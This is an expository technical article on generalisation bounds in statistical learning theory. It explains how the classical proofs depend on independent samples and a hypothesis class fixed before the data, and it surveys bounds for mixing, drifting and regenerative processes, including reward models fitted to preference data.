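# Statistical learning guarantees when training data are dependent or the hypothesis class depends on the data

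## The classical guarantee and the two assumptions behind it

Statistical learning theory studies how well a model fitted to a finite sample will perform on data outside that sample. Its best-known results bound how much a model's average error on new data can exceed its average error on the training data. These bounds hold with high probability over the draw of the sample and shrink as the sample grows. Theorists use such bounds to argue that a classifier, or a model of people's preferences, has learned general patterns and not just the quirks of its training set.

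Most of these results assume that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the set of candidate models was fixed before anyone looked at the data. Both assumptions often fail. For example, web pages repeat one another, one person labels hundreds of examples, and researchers choose features after looking at the data they will later fit. The proof of the basic theorem is short enough to give in full, and it uses each assumption at a specific step.

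### Picking a rule from a list

Suppose an engineer building a mail filter has 10,000 messages, each labeled by a user as spam or not spam, and a list of one million candidate rules, such as flagging any message that contains the word "prize" and more than three links. The list is the hypothesis class $\mathcal H$, the set of candidate models from which a learning method picks one. Its size is $M$. The loss is the penalty for a prediction, here 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

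The training loss $\hat L(h)$ of a rule $h$ is the share of the 10,000 messages it gets wrong. Its expected loss $L(h)$ is the probability that it gets a new message wrong. The engineer cares about the expected loss but can compute only the training loss. The difference $L(h)-\hat L(h)$ is the generalisation gap.

Empirical risk minimisation picks the candidate with the smallest average loss on the training data. The danger is that a poor candidate can do well on those data by chance. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the method to choosing an archer for a competition after giving each one a single trial shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck.

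Many models output probabilities instead of labels, and these are usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the candidate that gives the observed data the highest probability. *09 Theory Notes*, from a course at the National University of Singapore, point out that this is equivalent to minimising the average loss when the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the observed label.

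### One candidate: the step that needs independence

Start with a single rule $h$ that the engineer wrote down before anyone collected a message. Let $Z_i$ be its loss on message $i$. Hoeffding's inequality states that if $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have mean $L(h)$, then

$$\Pr\big(|\hat L(h)-L(h)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Seldin proves it in the standard way. Pick any $\lambda>0$. The sum of the $Z_i-L(h)$ reaches $n\varepsilon$ exactly when $e^{\lambda\sum_i(Z_i-L(h))}$ reaches $e^{\lambda n\varepsilon}$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean $m$ reaches $t$ with probability at most $m/t$, so

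$$\Pr\Big(\sum_i (Z_i-L(h))\ge n\varepsilon\Big)\le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\;\mathbb E\Big[\prod_i e^{\lambda(Z_i-L(h))}\Big].$$

The key step uses independence. The expectation of a product of independent variables is the product of their expectations, so the right-hand side splits into $n$ factors $\mathbb E[e^{\lambda(Z_i-L(h))}]$. Each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, which needs only the bounded range. The bound becomes $e^{n\lambda^2/8-\lambda n\varepsilon}$, and choosing $\lambda=4\varepsilon$ minimizes it, giving $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same argument bounds deviations in the other direction, and adding the two bounds gives the factor 2.

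Without independence, the expectation need not factor, and Seldin stresses that the theorem itself can then fail, not just this proof. In an extreme case, the sample is a single fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1 and copied $n$ times. Each entry has mean one half, but their average is always 0 or 1, so it differs from the mean by exactly one half however large $n$ is.

Independence is sufficient but not necessary. Draws without replacement from a finite pool depend on one another, yet Seldin gives a version of Hoeffding's inequality for them with the same right-hand side.

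### A million candidates: the step that needs a fixed list

With 10,000 messages and a 5% chance of failure, the single-rule inequality gives a gap of about 0.014. The engineer can't apply that figure to the rule that empirical risk minimisation selects, because that rule depends on the sample. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) makes this objection and gives the usual solution, which is to bound the gap for every rule on the list at once.

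Call $B_h$ the event that rule $h$ has a training loss at least $\varepsilon$ away from its expected loss. By the union bound, the probability that any of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. There are $M$ events, each with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, so the chance that even one rule misleads is at most $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Set this equal to the failure probability $\delta$ and solve:

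$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule on the list has a gap of at most $\varepsilon$, including the one the engineer picks, however she picks it. Her rule's expected loss is also within $2\varepsilon$ of the lowest on the list, because its training loss is no higher than the best rule's and each of these two training losses is within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding expected loss.

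The sum in this argument has one term per rule, and each term is Hoeffding's inequality for a rule that stays the same whatever sample turns up. That is where the proof needs a list that predates the data. (Strictly, the list only has to be independent of the sample. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that Hoeffding's inequality applies unchanged to a predictor fitted on another, independent training set, which is why validation sets work.)

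For one million rules, 10,000 messages and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives a gap of about 0.030, roughly double the gap for testing a single rule. A billion rules would raise it only to 0.035, because the gap depends on the logarithm of the class size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this logarithm as the penalty for searching. *Lecture 17* (Mukund, 2020) states the same theorem as a required sample size, $n\ge(\ln M+\ln(2/\delta))/(2\varepsilon^2)$. With a million rules, the engineer would need about 87,500 messages to reduce the gap to 0.01.

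The rate is faster when some rule on the list makes no mistakes. This is the simplest case of a realisable class, which is one that contains the true data-generating model. Because the messages are independent, the probabilities of classifying each one correctly again multiply, so any rule with expected loss above $\varepsilon$ gets all $n$ right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-n\varepsilon}$. A union bound over the list then shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule with a perfect training record has expected loss at most $\ln(M/\delta)/n$, or about 0.0017 with the same numbers.

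### A copied sample and a memorising rule

Suppose a fault in the mail server saved each of 1,000 distinct messages ten times, producing the 10,000 messages. Every rule has the same training loss on the 10,000 as on the 1,000, so empirical risk minimisation picks the same rule from either set. The correct figure is therefore about 0.094, the value for $n=1{,}000$. Using $n=10{,}000$ in the formula gives 0.030, which is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$.

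In the proof, ten independent messages contribute at most $e^{10\lambda^2/8}$ to the product. Ten copies of one message contribute $\mathbb E[e^{10\lambda(Z-L(h))}]$, for which the bound is only $e^{100\lambda^2/8}$. With the gap kept at 0.030, the union bound limits the probability of failure only to about 347,000, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent examples that would give the same guarantee, is 1,000. The faster bound for flawless rules loses even more, growing by a factor of ten from 0.0017 to 0.017. Real data rarely consist of exact copies, and the main difficulty is finding the effective sample size when the copies are only partial.

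The guarantee can also fail when the 10,000 messages are independent, if the engineer reads them before choosing her hypothesis class. Suppose she then writes a single rule that returns the recorded verdict for any message in the sample and "not spam" for any other message. Her hypothesis class has one member, so the formula with $M=1$ gives a gap of 0.014, and the training loss is zero. But if new messages never repeat old ones and 40% of them are spam, the expected loss is 0.4. If 70% were spam, the expected loss would be 0.7 and the training loss would still be zero.

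The first step fails here. The losses $Z_i$ are all zero, so their average concentrates around zero, which is not the rule's expected loss on new messages. Seldin explains this in terms of exchange. Swapping a sample message with a new one leaves a rule unchanged if it was fixed in advance, but changes it if it depends on the sample.

The engineer should have set $M$ to the number of rules that the procedure could have returned, counting every possible sample. Seldin gives an example with $2n$ students, where the task is to predict from a student's number whether the birthday falls on an even day. The class contains every possible mapping from numbers to even or odd, so it has $2^{2n}$ members, and the procedure observes $n$ students. Some mapping always fits all the observed students, yet its expected loss is at least 1/4, because at least half the students are outside the sample and a guess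 about them is wrong half the time. With $M=2^{2n}$, the formula bounds the gap by a number above 0.8, which is correct but too large to be useful. Counting only the selected mapping, with $M=1$, gives a small bound that is false.

Either failure can happen without the other, and fixing one does not fix the other. With copied messages and a list of rules fixed in advance, each rule's training loss is still correct on average but noisier than the engineer thinks, and more distinct messages will shrink the gap. The memorising rule's training loss is biased, and neither removing duplicates nor adding messages corrects that. Even with a million independent messages, the rule still makes no errors on the training data but misclassifies 40% of new mail.

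### Infinite classes

A neural network has continuous weights, so its class is infinite and $\ln M$ with it. There are two standard replacements.

The covering number of a class is the smallest number of candidates needed so that every member of the class is within a set distance of one of them. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) extends the finite theorem to networks by covering the set of networks with finitely many small balls and applying the theorem to their centres. If every member's loss is within $r$ of some centre's loss on every example, its training loss and expected loss are each within $r$ of that centre's, so the gap between the two losses differs by at most $2r$. For a model with $d$ bounded parameters and a loss that varies smoothly in them, the logarithm of the covering number grows roughly like $d\ln(1/r)$. This logarithm replaces $\ln M$ in the finite bound,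 so the bound now depends on the number of parameters.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can correlate with random plus and minus signs attached to the sample:

$$\mathfrak R_n=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell_i(h)\Big],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance and $\ell_i(h)$ is the loss of $h$ on example $i$. For losses between 0 and 1, every member of the class has a gap of at most $2\mathfrak R_n+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. A single fixed rule has complexity zero. A class that can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample has complexity one half, and the bound then exceeds 1.

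This version also requires both assumptions. Its proof compares the sample with a second, imaginary one and swaps examples between the two. The swap leaves the probabilities unchanged only if the examples are independent, and it leaves the class unchanged only if the class doesn't depend on the sample. *Introduction to Machine Learning* notes that all the concentration proofs for such suprema use a union bound at some point, often after much preparation, so the finite case is a fair guide to where the proofs fail without these assumptions.

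### Preference data and maximum likelihood

A reward model is a function $r(x,a)$ that scores a response $a$ to a prompt $x$. Developers fit it to human or machine preferences between pairs of responses and then train a language model to score well on it. To connect scores to choices they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

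$$\Pr(a\text{ preferred to }b\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the probability of preferring either one is 0.5. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response is preferred with probability 0.73, and if they differ by 3, with probability 0.95. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the reward. Guarantees are therefore cleaner when stated for the probabilities.

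Let the class be a fixed list of $M$ reward functions, one of which is the true one, and let the data be $n$ independent comparisons. Write $p^*$ for the true preference probability and $\hat p$ for the maximum-likelihood choice. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat p-p^*)^2\big]\le\frac{2\ln(M/\delta)}{n},$$

where the expectation is over new prompts and response pairs. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) states the lemma behind this, with the same right-hand side, for the squared Hellinger distance. For two possible outcomes that distance is $(\sqrt p-\sqrt{p^*})^2+(\sqrt{1-p}-\sqrt{1-p^*})^2$, and a line of Cauchy–Schwarz shows that it is at least $(p-p^*)^2$.

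Hoeffding's inequality can't prove this directly because the log-loss has no upper limit. A candidate that assigns near-zero probability to an outcome that then occurs has a very large loss. *PASTA* (2025) treats this as the main difficulty and handles it by mixing a little of the true distribution into every candidate in the proof. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) assumes bounded rewards, which also bounds the log-loss.

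For a finite class, a shorter proof uses square roots of likelihood ratios. Let $D^2(p)$ be the average squared Hellinger distance between a candidate $p$ and the true distribution. On one random comparison, the square root of the candidate's likelihood divided by the true likelihood has expectation $1-D^2(p)/2$. By independence, the product of these square roots over $n$ comparisons has expectation $(1-D^2(p)/2)^n\le e^{-nD^2(p)/2}$. If the candidate fits the data at least as well as the true distribution, the product is at least 1, which by Markov's inequality has probability at most $e^{-nD^2(p)/2}$. By a union bound over the $M$ candidates, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no candidate with $D^2(p)$ above $2\ln(M/\delta)/n$ fits as well as the true distribution. The true distribution is itself a candidate, so the maximum likelihood candidate fits at least as well, and its $D^2$ is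 therefore at most $2\ln(M/\delta)/n$ with the same probability.

As before, the product requires independence and the sum requires a fixed list. Only the last line uses realisability. A conditional version of the product still holds when each comparison depends on earlier ones. With one million reward functions and 10,000 comparisons, the mean squared error is at most 0.0034, or a typical error of about 0.06 in the preference probability. If the 10,000 comparisons are 1,000 distinct ones, each copied ten times, the bound on the typical error rises to about 0.18.

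The bound changes little for infinite classes. *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (2023) has a bound of the same form that replaces $M$ with a bracketing number, a covering number built from pairs of functions that enclose each candidate from below and above. As *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy* (2021) notes, the cover is used only in the analysis, so fitting the model does not require building it. For deep networks, Luo and colleagues also drop realisability. They bound the shortfall in expected log-likelihood by an approximation error, which is the shortfall of the best network in the class, plus twice the largest gap over the class.

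The guarantee covers only prompts and pairs like those in the training data. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), a theoretical paper on learning a language model from pairwise preferences, proves a bound on the distance to an ideal language model. The bound is proportional to $\ln(M/\delta)/n$, multiplied by a coverage constant because the responses in the data came from a different model. The paper assumes independent samples and a finite class that contains the target, and it calls this second assumption, realisability, standard in the alignment literature. That seems fair as a description of the theory, but the set-up is doubtful as a description of practice, since real comparisons share prompts and raters, and a developer may choose the candidate rewards after seeing the data.

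Realisability does not protect against choosing the class after seeing the data. Suppose a class contains the true reward function, so it is realisable, and one other function, written after seeing the data, that gives +20 to every response a rater preferred, −20 to every response a rater rejected, and zero to everything else. The second function assigns probability almost 1 to each recorded choice, so maximum likelihood selects it. With $M=2$, the formula bounds the mean squared error at 0.0007. But on new pairs the selected function gives both responses zero and so predicts a probability of 0.5. If the true probability is 0.9, the actual squared error is 0.16.

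## Mixing and the effective sample size

Neighbouring messages in a real mail stream resemble one another. A spam campaign sends a burst of similar messages and then stops, so one message is a much better guide to the next than to one that arrives a month later. Mixing means that the dependence between observations weakens as the time between them grows. If the engineer knows how fast it weakens, she can calculate an effective sample size and keep using the classical theorems.

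Ignoring even short-range dependence can make an average seem much more accurate than it is. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) simulates 360 observations from a sequence in which any two observations more than ten steps apart are independent. The average missed its mean by 0.10 in 6.8% of 20,000 runs. The corresponding figure for independent observations is 0.15%.

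### Two measures of dependence

A sequence $Z_1,Z_2,\dots$ is stationary if all stretches of the same length have the same joint distribution. Every message then has the same distribution, and $L(h)$ is the expected loss of $h$ on a fresh, independent message from that distribution.

Bradley (2005), in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions*, catalogues eight ways to measure dependence between the past and the future. Learning theorists mostly use two of them. For a stationary sequence, write "past" for everything up to time $t$, and let $A$ range over events that concern only times $t+k$ and later. Then

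$$\beta(k)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{A}\big|\Pr(A\mid\text{past})-\Pr(A)\big|\Big],\qquad \phi(k)=\sup_{A,B}\big|\Pr(A\mid B)-\Pr(A)\big|,$$

where $B$ ranges over past events with positive probability. Both coefficients ask how much knowledge of the past can shift the probability of a later event. The $\beta$ coefficient averages the shift over all possible pasts, and the $\phi$ coefficient takes the worst past. A sequence is $\beta$-mixing if $\beta(k)$ tends to zero as $k$ grows, and $\phi$-mixing if $\phi(k)$ does. Since an average is never larger than a maximum, $\beta(k)\le\phi(k)$, and $\phi$-mixing implies $\beta$-mixing.

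A Markov chain is a sequence whose next state depends on the past only through the current state. Suppose the mail server is either in a spam campaign, which happens 1% of the time, or in normal traffic. Let a campaign start with probability 0.001 at each message and end with probability 0.099. The second eigenvalue of the transition matrix is $\lambda=1-0.001-0.099=0.9$, and a short calculation gives

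$$\beta(k)=2\pi_0\pi_1|\lambda|^k,\qquad\phi(k)=\max(\pi_0,\pi_1)\,|\lambda|^k,$$

where $\pi_0=0.99$ and $\pi_1=0.01$ are the long-run shares of the two states. Twenty messages ahead, $\beta$ is 0.0024 and $\phi$ is 0.12. The worst past is one that ends in a campaign, and $\beta$ gives that past little weight because it is rare. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a bound of the same form, $\beta(k)\le C|\lambda_2|^k$, to compute an effective sample size directly from a transition matrix.

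In a chain with finitely many states, the two coefficients usually shrink at the same rate, but with infinitely many states they can behave quite differently. For example, if the autoregressive process $U_t=0.9\,U_{t-1}+\text{noise}$ with normally distributed noise reaches a million, it will still be around 5,000 fifty steps later. For any $k$, a sufficiently extreme starting value predicts the state $k$ steps ahead almost perfectly, so $\phi(k)$ never falls. Such values are so rare that they hardly affect the average, and $\beta(k)$ falls exponentially. A theorem that assumes $\phi$-mixing therefore excludes one of the simplest time series models.

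### Cutting the sequence into blocks

The standard way to use these coefficients is to couple the dependent sequence with a sequence of independent blocks, as Yu did in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences* (1994). Mohri and Rostamizadeh give a clear version of the argument in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*.

We cut the $n$ observations into $2\mu$ consecutive blocks of length $a$, so that $n=2a\mu$, and separate the odd-numbered blocks from the even-numbered ones. Each odd block is $a$ observations away from the next. We replace the last odd block with a copy that has the same distribution but is independent of the earlier odd blocks. By the definition of $\beta$, this changes the probability of any event defined on the odd blocks by at most $\beta(a)$. We then do the same for each earlier odd block in turn, except the first,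 which has no predecessor. After $\mu-1$ replacements, all the odd blocks are independent, and the probability of any such event has changed by at most $(\mu-1)\beta(a)$.

The training loss is the average of the loss on the odd blocks and the loss on the even blocks. If some rule's expected loss exceeds its training loss by more than $\varepsilon$, it must exceed the average on at least one of the two halves by more than $\varepsilon$. By stationarity both halves have the same distribution, so the union bound contributes a factor of 2. Within a half, the average loss over each block is a number between 0 and 1, and the $\mu$ block averages are now independent. Hoeffding's inequality applies to them as it did to single messages. For a list of $M$ rules fixed in advance,

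$$\Pr\big(\text{some rule has } L(h)-\hat L(h)>\varepsilon\big)\le 2Me^{-2\mu\varepsilon^2}+2(\mu-1)\beta(a).$$

The number of blocks $\mu$ has taken the place of $n$. The replacement cost is not multiplied by $M$, because "some rule misleads" is a single event and the replacement happens once for that event. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives the same formula as before, with two substitutions:

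$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta')}{2\mu}},\qquad \delta'=\delta-2(\mu-1)\beta(a).$$

For infinite classes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh replace the union bound over rules with Rademacher complexity. With losses between 0 and 1, every member of the class satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(h)\le\hat L(h)+2\mathfrak R_\mu+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2\mu}}.$$

Here $\mathfrak R_\mu$ is the complexity of the class on $\mu$ independent examples. It involves single examples rather than blocks because a block average is an average over positions in the block, and the $\mu$ examples at each position are independent after the replacement. A second version of the theorem lets the engineer estimate the complexity from her data, using one observation per block. This version doubles the term that accounts for the replacement, to $4(\mu-1)\beta(a)$, and has larger constants.

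The replacement term $2(\mu-1)\beta(a)$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, so the bound on the probability of a deviation never drops below it, however large the deviation. *Stability Bound for Stationary Phi-mixing and Beta-mixing Processes* (2008) analyses algorithms whose output changes little when one training example changes. Its bound under $\phi$-mixing is purely exponential and so has no such floor, but its bound under $\beta$-mixing is not purely exponential.

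### What 10,000 dependent messages are worth

Suppose $\beta(k)=e^{-k}$ and the engineer picks blocks of 12. Her 10,000 messages give $\mu=416$ blocks in each half, with 16 messages left over. Replacing the blocks with independent ones adds $2\times415\times e^{-12}$, or about 0.005, to the failure probability. The version that estimates the complexity from the data adds about 0.010. For a list of a million rules and $\delta=0.05$, the gap is 0.145, compared with 0.030 for independent messages.

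She can't shorten the blocks much. Blocks of 9 would add 0.14 to the failure probability, and she allows only 0.05 in total. Blocks of 11 are slightly better than blocks of 12 and give a gap of 0.140.

Slower mixing requires longer blocks. The table compares exponential mixing with a memory ten times longer and polynomial mixing, where $\beta(k)$ falls as a power of $k$.

| $\beta(k)$ | $n$ | Block length $a$ | Blocks $\mu$ | Replacement cost | Gap for a million rules |
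|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-k}$ | 10,000 | 12 | 416 | 0.005 | 0.145 |
| $e^{-k/10}$ | 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.004 | 0.42 |
| $k^{-2}$ | 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.010 | 0.42 |
| $e^{-k/10}$ | 1,000,000 | 150 | 3,333 | 0.002 | 0.051 |
| $k^{-2}$ | 1,000,000 | 464 | 1,077 | 0.010 | 0.091 |

With 10,000 messages, the two slower processes give equally few blocks. With a hundred times as much data, the exponential process has 67 times as many blocks and the polynomial one only about 22 times as many. This is because the block length has to grow only like $\ln n$ under exponential mixing, but like $n^{1/3}$ under $k^{-2}$ mixing. The polynomial process is therefore left with about $n^{2/3}$ blocks, and its gap shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$.

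These block counts probably far understate the information in the data. Hoeffding's inequality treats each block average as one observation, as if the messages in a block were copies of each other. For a two-state chain with $\lambda=e^{-1}$, which mixes at least as fast as assumed in the first row, the variance of the share of time in one state is $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)\approx2.2$ times its value for independent draws. By that measure, 10,000 observations are equivalent to about 4,600 independent draws, compared with the block count of 416.

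Results for large samples also show less loss from dependence. For Vapnik–Chervonenkis classes, which can label a large sample in only a limited number of ways, Yu proved a uniform rate of $n^{-s/(1+s)}$ when the mixing coefficients decay slightly faster than $n^{-s}$. At $s=1$ this is already $n^{-1/2}$, the rate for independent data. In *Processus empiriques absolument réguliers et entropie universelle*, Rio proved a uniform central limit theorem for suitable classes whenever the sum of the $\beta(k)$ is finite, as when $\beta(k) = k^{-2}$.

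Blocking also gives weaker bounds for rules that make no errors on the sample. With independent data, such rules have a faster $1/n$ rate, which relies on a small variance. *Uniform error bounds for quantized dynamical models* (2026) explains that blocks don't easily give this rate because the dependence inside a block distorts the variance of its average. The paper instead keeps single points with gaps between them. If the engineer keeps every thirteenth message, she has 769 nearly independent ones, and treating them as fully independent adds at most 0.002 to the probability that the bound fails when $\beta(k)=e^{-k}$. A rule that makes no errors on the full sample makes none on these, so its expected loss is at most $\ln(M/\delta')/769$, or about 0.022, compared with 0.0017 for 10,000 independent messages.

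### The route through online learning

Other proofs replace the union bound over candidates with an imaginary game in which an online learner plays $n$ rounds. In round $t$, the learner picks a probability distribution $P_t$ over the hypothesis class before seeing $Z_t$. Its penalty is then the average of $c_t(h)=\ell_t(h)-L(h)$ under $P_t$, where $\ell_t(h)$ is the loss of $h$ on $Z_t$. Its regret against a fixed candidate is its total penalty minus the candidate's total penalty.

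Let the fixed candidate be $\hat h$, the model that the engineer's training method actually returned. Its generalisation gap is minus the average of the $c_t(\hat h)$. Adding and subtracting the learner's cost gives

$$L(\hat h)-\hat L(\hat h)=\frac{\text{Regret}(\hat h)}{n}-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbb E_{h\sim P_t}[c_t(h)].$$

Lugosi and Neu found this identity for independent data in 2023. It holds for any online learner, and because the learner exists only in the proof, it may even use the true expected losses. With independent data, $P_t$ depends only on earlier messages, and the new message is independent of them. Each cost in the sum therefore has mean zero given everything before it, so the costs are martingale differences and their average is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The learner can use exponential weights, a method that shifts probability towards candidates with low past costs. On a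 list of $M$ candidates its regret is at most $\sqrt{2n\ln M}$, which recovers the logarithm of the class size without a union bound over the list. For infinite classes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces $\ln M$. It measures how far the final choice, now a distribution over candidates, is from a distribution fixed in advance.

Dependence breaks the mean-zero step. The learner's choice in round $t$ reflects $Z_{t-1}$, which helps to predict $Z_t$.

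Agarwal and Duchi dealt with this in 2012 for models that an online algorithm produces. According to *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024), they assumed that the loss varies smoothly and the algorithm is stable. Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion*, extended the idea to any training method. They evaluate the online learner's choice from round $t$ on the message from round $t+\tau$, which is nearly independent of it. A stable learner's choice changes little in $\tau$ rounds, so using the later message adds only a small error. Unlike earlier bounds of this kind, theirs don't require the training method itself to be stable. They prove that the exponential weights algorithm is stable enough to serve as the online learner. Their bound on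 the average gap uses $\beta$, and their high-probability bound uses $\phi$.

Abélès and colleagues drop the stability condition by making the learner wait. In round $t$ it may use only messages up to $t-d$. They assume that, given any such past, the expected loss of any candidate on $Z_t$ falls short of $L(h)$ by at most $\phi_d$. The costs then have nearly zero mean, and a concentration argument applies separately to each of the $d$ subsequences of every $d$th message. To bound the regret they run $d$ copies of an ordinary learner, each responsible for every $d$th round. With probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is at most

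$$\frac{\text{Regret}_d}{n}+\phi_d+\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\text{Regret}_d$ is the regret of the delayed learner, typically of order $\sqrt{dn}$. The effective sample size is therefore about $n/d$.

This theorem improves on blocking mainly by changing where the dependence enters. Blocking adds $\beta(a)$ to the failure probability once for every replaced block, so $a$ must be long enough to make $\mu\beta(a)$ much smaller than $\delta$. The theorem adds $\phi_d$ only once, to the gap, so $\phi_d$ needs only to be about as small as the gap itself. If $\phi_d=d^{-r}$, the gap shrinks like $n^{-r/(1+2r)}$, which is $n^{-0.4}$ for $r=2$, compared with $n^{-1/3}$ for the simple blocking bound. With a million messages and a million rules, a delay of 12 gives a gap of 0.034. For the same case, blocking gives 0.091 in the table and would give 0.075 with the best block length.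 With 10,000 messages and $\phi_d=e^{-d}$, though, the best delay is 4 and the gap is 0.17, slightly worse than blocking, because the constants in this theorem are larger.

Each of the two 2024 papers describes the other's assumptions as stronger, and each is partly right. Abélès and colleagues need neither a smooth loss nor a stable learner, and their condition concerns only the losses, not the whole distribution of the data. They present it as weaker than $\beta$-mixing, but it has to hold after every past, which in Bradley's terms makes it closer to $\phi$-mixing, and the autoregressive process above can violate it. For a fixed learning rate, which controls how fast exponential weights react, the bound of Chatterjee and colleagues is better when the divergence is large, as they argue, because the dependence adds a term instead of multiplying the divergence. If the learning rate is chosen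 to minimise each bound, both grow like $\sqrt{\text{delay} \times \text{divergence} / n}$.

*Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) gave a comparable bound for $\beta$-mixing data using Yu's blocking method. Abélès and colleagues concede that the older bound may converge faster when the training error is close to zero.

### Estimating the dependence from one sequence

All of these formulas require a value for $\beta(a)$ or $\phi_d$, which the engineer would have to estimate from one stream of mail. Chatterjee and colleagues say there is no practical way to find the decay rate of an unknown process, or even to tell whether it mixes, without knowing something else about it, such as that it is a Markov chain.

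For example, suppose the stream has two regimes with different kinds of spam and switches between them with probability one in a million at each message, and that messages are independent within each regime. About 99% of samples of 10,000 messages contain no switch. If the regimes are easy to tell apart, $\beta(k)$ is close to one half for $k$ in the thousands, but no calculation on a sample without a switch can reveal this, because the sample looks exactly like independent data.

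Statisticians have estimators of $\beta(k)$ that converge as the sequence grows. According to Karagulyan and Alquier (2025), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, the general estimators come without confidence intervals, so an engineer can't put the estimate into a bound and still claim a 95% guarantee. Assuming a value instead is no better. In their example, someone assumes that a measure of mixing speed is at least 0.1. The bound is wrong if the true value is 0.05 and far too loose if it is 0.9.

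Their own solution works for Markov chains with finitely many states. It uses the pseudo-spectral gap $\gamma_{ps}$, which measures how quickly the influence of a chain's past states fades and equals $1-\lambda^2$ in the two-state case. The effective sample size in their bound is roughly $n\gamma_{ps}$. Because an existing estimator of $\gamma_{ps}$ has a known error probability, they can replace the unknown gap with an estimate, and in their simulations this made the bound only slightly looser. The guarantee still assumes that $n$ is larger than $1/\gamma_{ps}$ by some margin. For a chain that switches once in a million steps, $\gamma_{ps}$ is about four in a million, so $n$ would have to exceed 250,000. The estimate is also less accurate when some state is rare, and infinite state spaces require strong extra assumptions.

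Banerjee and Alquier (2026), in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, avoid estimating any coefficient. They study processes that occasionally start afresh, as a queue does each time it empties. The stretches between restarts, called cycles, are independent of one another however strong the dependence inside them. The process sets its own block boundaries, and the engineer needs no gaps between blocks. If the completed cycles have lengths $\Delta_1,\Delta_2,\dots$, the leading term of the bound is proportional to

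$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_j\Delta_j^2}}{\sum_j\Delta_j},$$

which she can compute from the data. When every message appears ten times in a row, each group of ten is a cycle, and for 10,000 messages this ratio is $1/\sqrt{1{,}000}$. That matches the effective sample size of 1,000 found earlier for copied data. In general the effective size is of order $n/m$, where $m$ is the mean cycle length, and Banerjee and Alquier prove that no method can improve on this dependence on $n$ and $m$ across all such processes.

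The bound still contains one unknown term, the contribution of cycles too long to have appeared in the sample. When long cycles are exponentially rare, this term is small compared with the rest, so an engineer can choose a model by minimising only the part she can compute. But a confidence interval that omits the term is valid only for large samples. She also has to observe the restarts. For the stream that switches once in a million messages, a sample of 10,000 messages would probably contain no complete cycle, and the bound is then correctly defined as infinite.

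### Drift and processes that never mix

Spam changes over the years, so a mail stream isn't stationary for long. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2017) proved generalisation bounds for mixing processes whose distribution changes over time. Let $L_t(h)$ be the expected loss of a rule at time $t$. Its future loss then exceeds its training loss by

$$\Big[L_{\text{future}}(h)-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^nL_t(h)\Big]+\Big[\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^nL_t(h)-\hat L(h)\Big].$$

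The second bracket is ordinary sampling error, and blocking still controls it because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require the blocks to have the same distribution. The first bracket is the drift, and more data of the same kind won't remove it. If a rule's error rate rises steadily from 5% to 15% over the sample, its average is 10% and its error rate on the next message is 15%, however many messages the sample contains. The engineer could use only the last tenth of the data, which reduces the drift from 5 percentage points to 0.5 but leaves her with 41 blocks of 12 instead of 416. The drift disappears over time if the process approaches a stationary one, which Kuznetsov and Mohri call asymptotic stationarity. Without an assumption like this, past data can't bound future drift.

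A process can also be stationary and never mix. Suppose a company draws one rater (a person who supplies preference labels) from a population split evenly between two tastes, and that rater labels all 10,000 comparisons. A candidate reward function mispredicts 10% of choices by people with one taste and 40% of choices by people with the other. Its expected loss over the population is 25%, but its training loss will settle near 10% or near 40%, so the gap stays near 15 percentage points however many comparisons the rater labels. Earlier choices reveal the rater's taste, so $\beta(k)$ stays at one half for every $k$, and the effective sample size for estimating the population loss is one.

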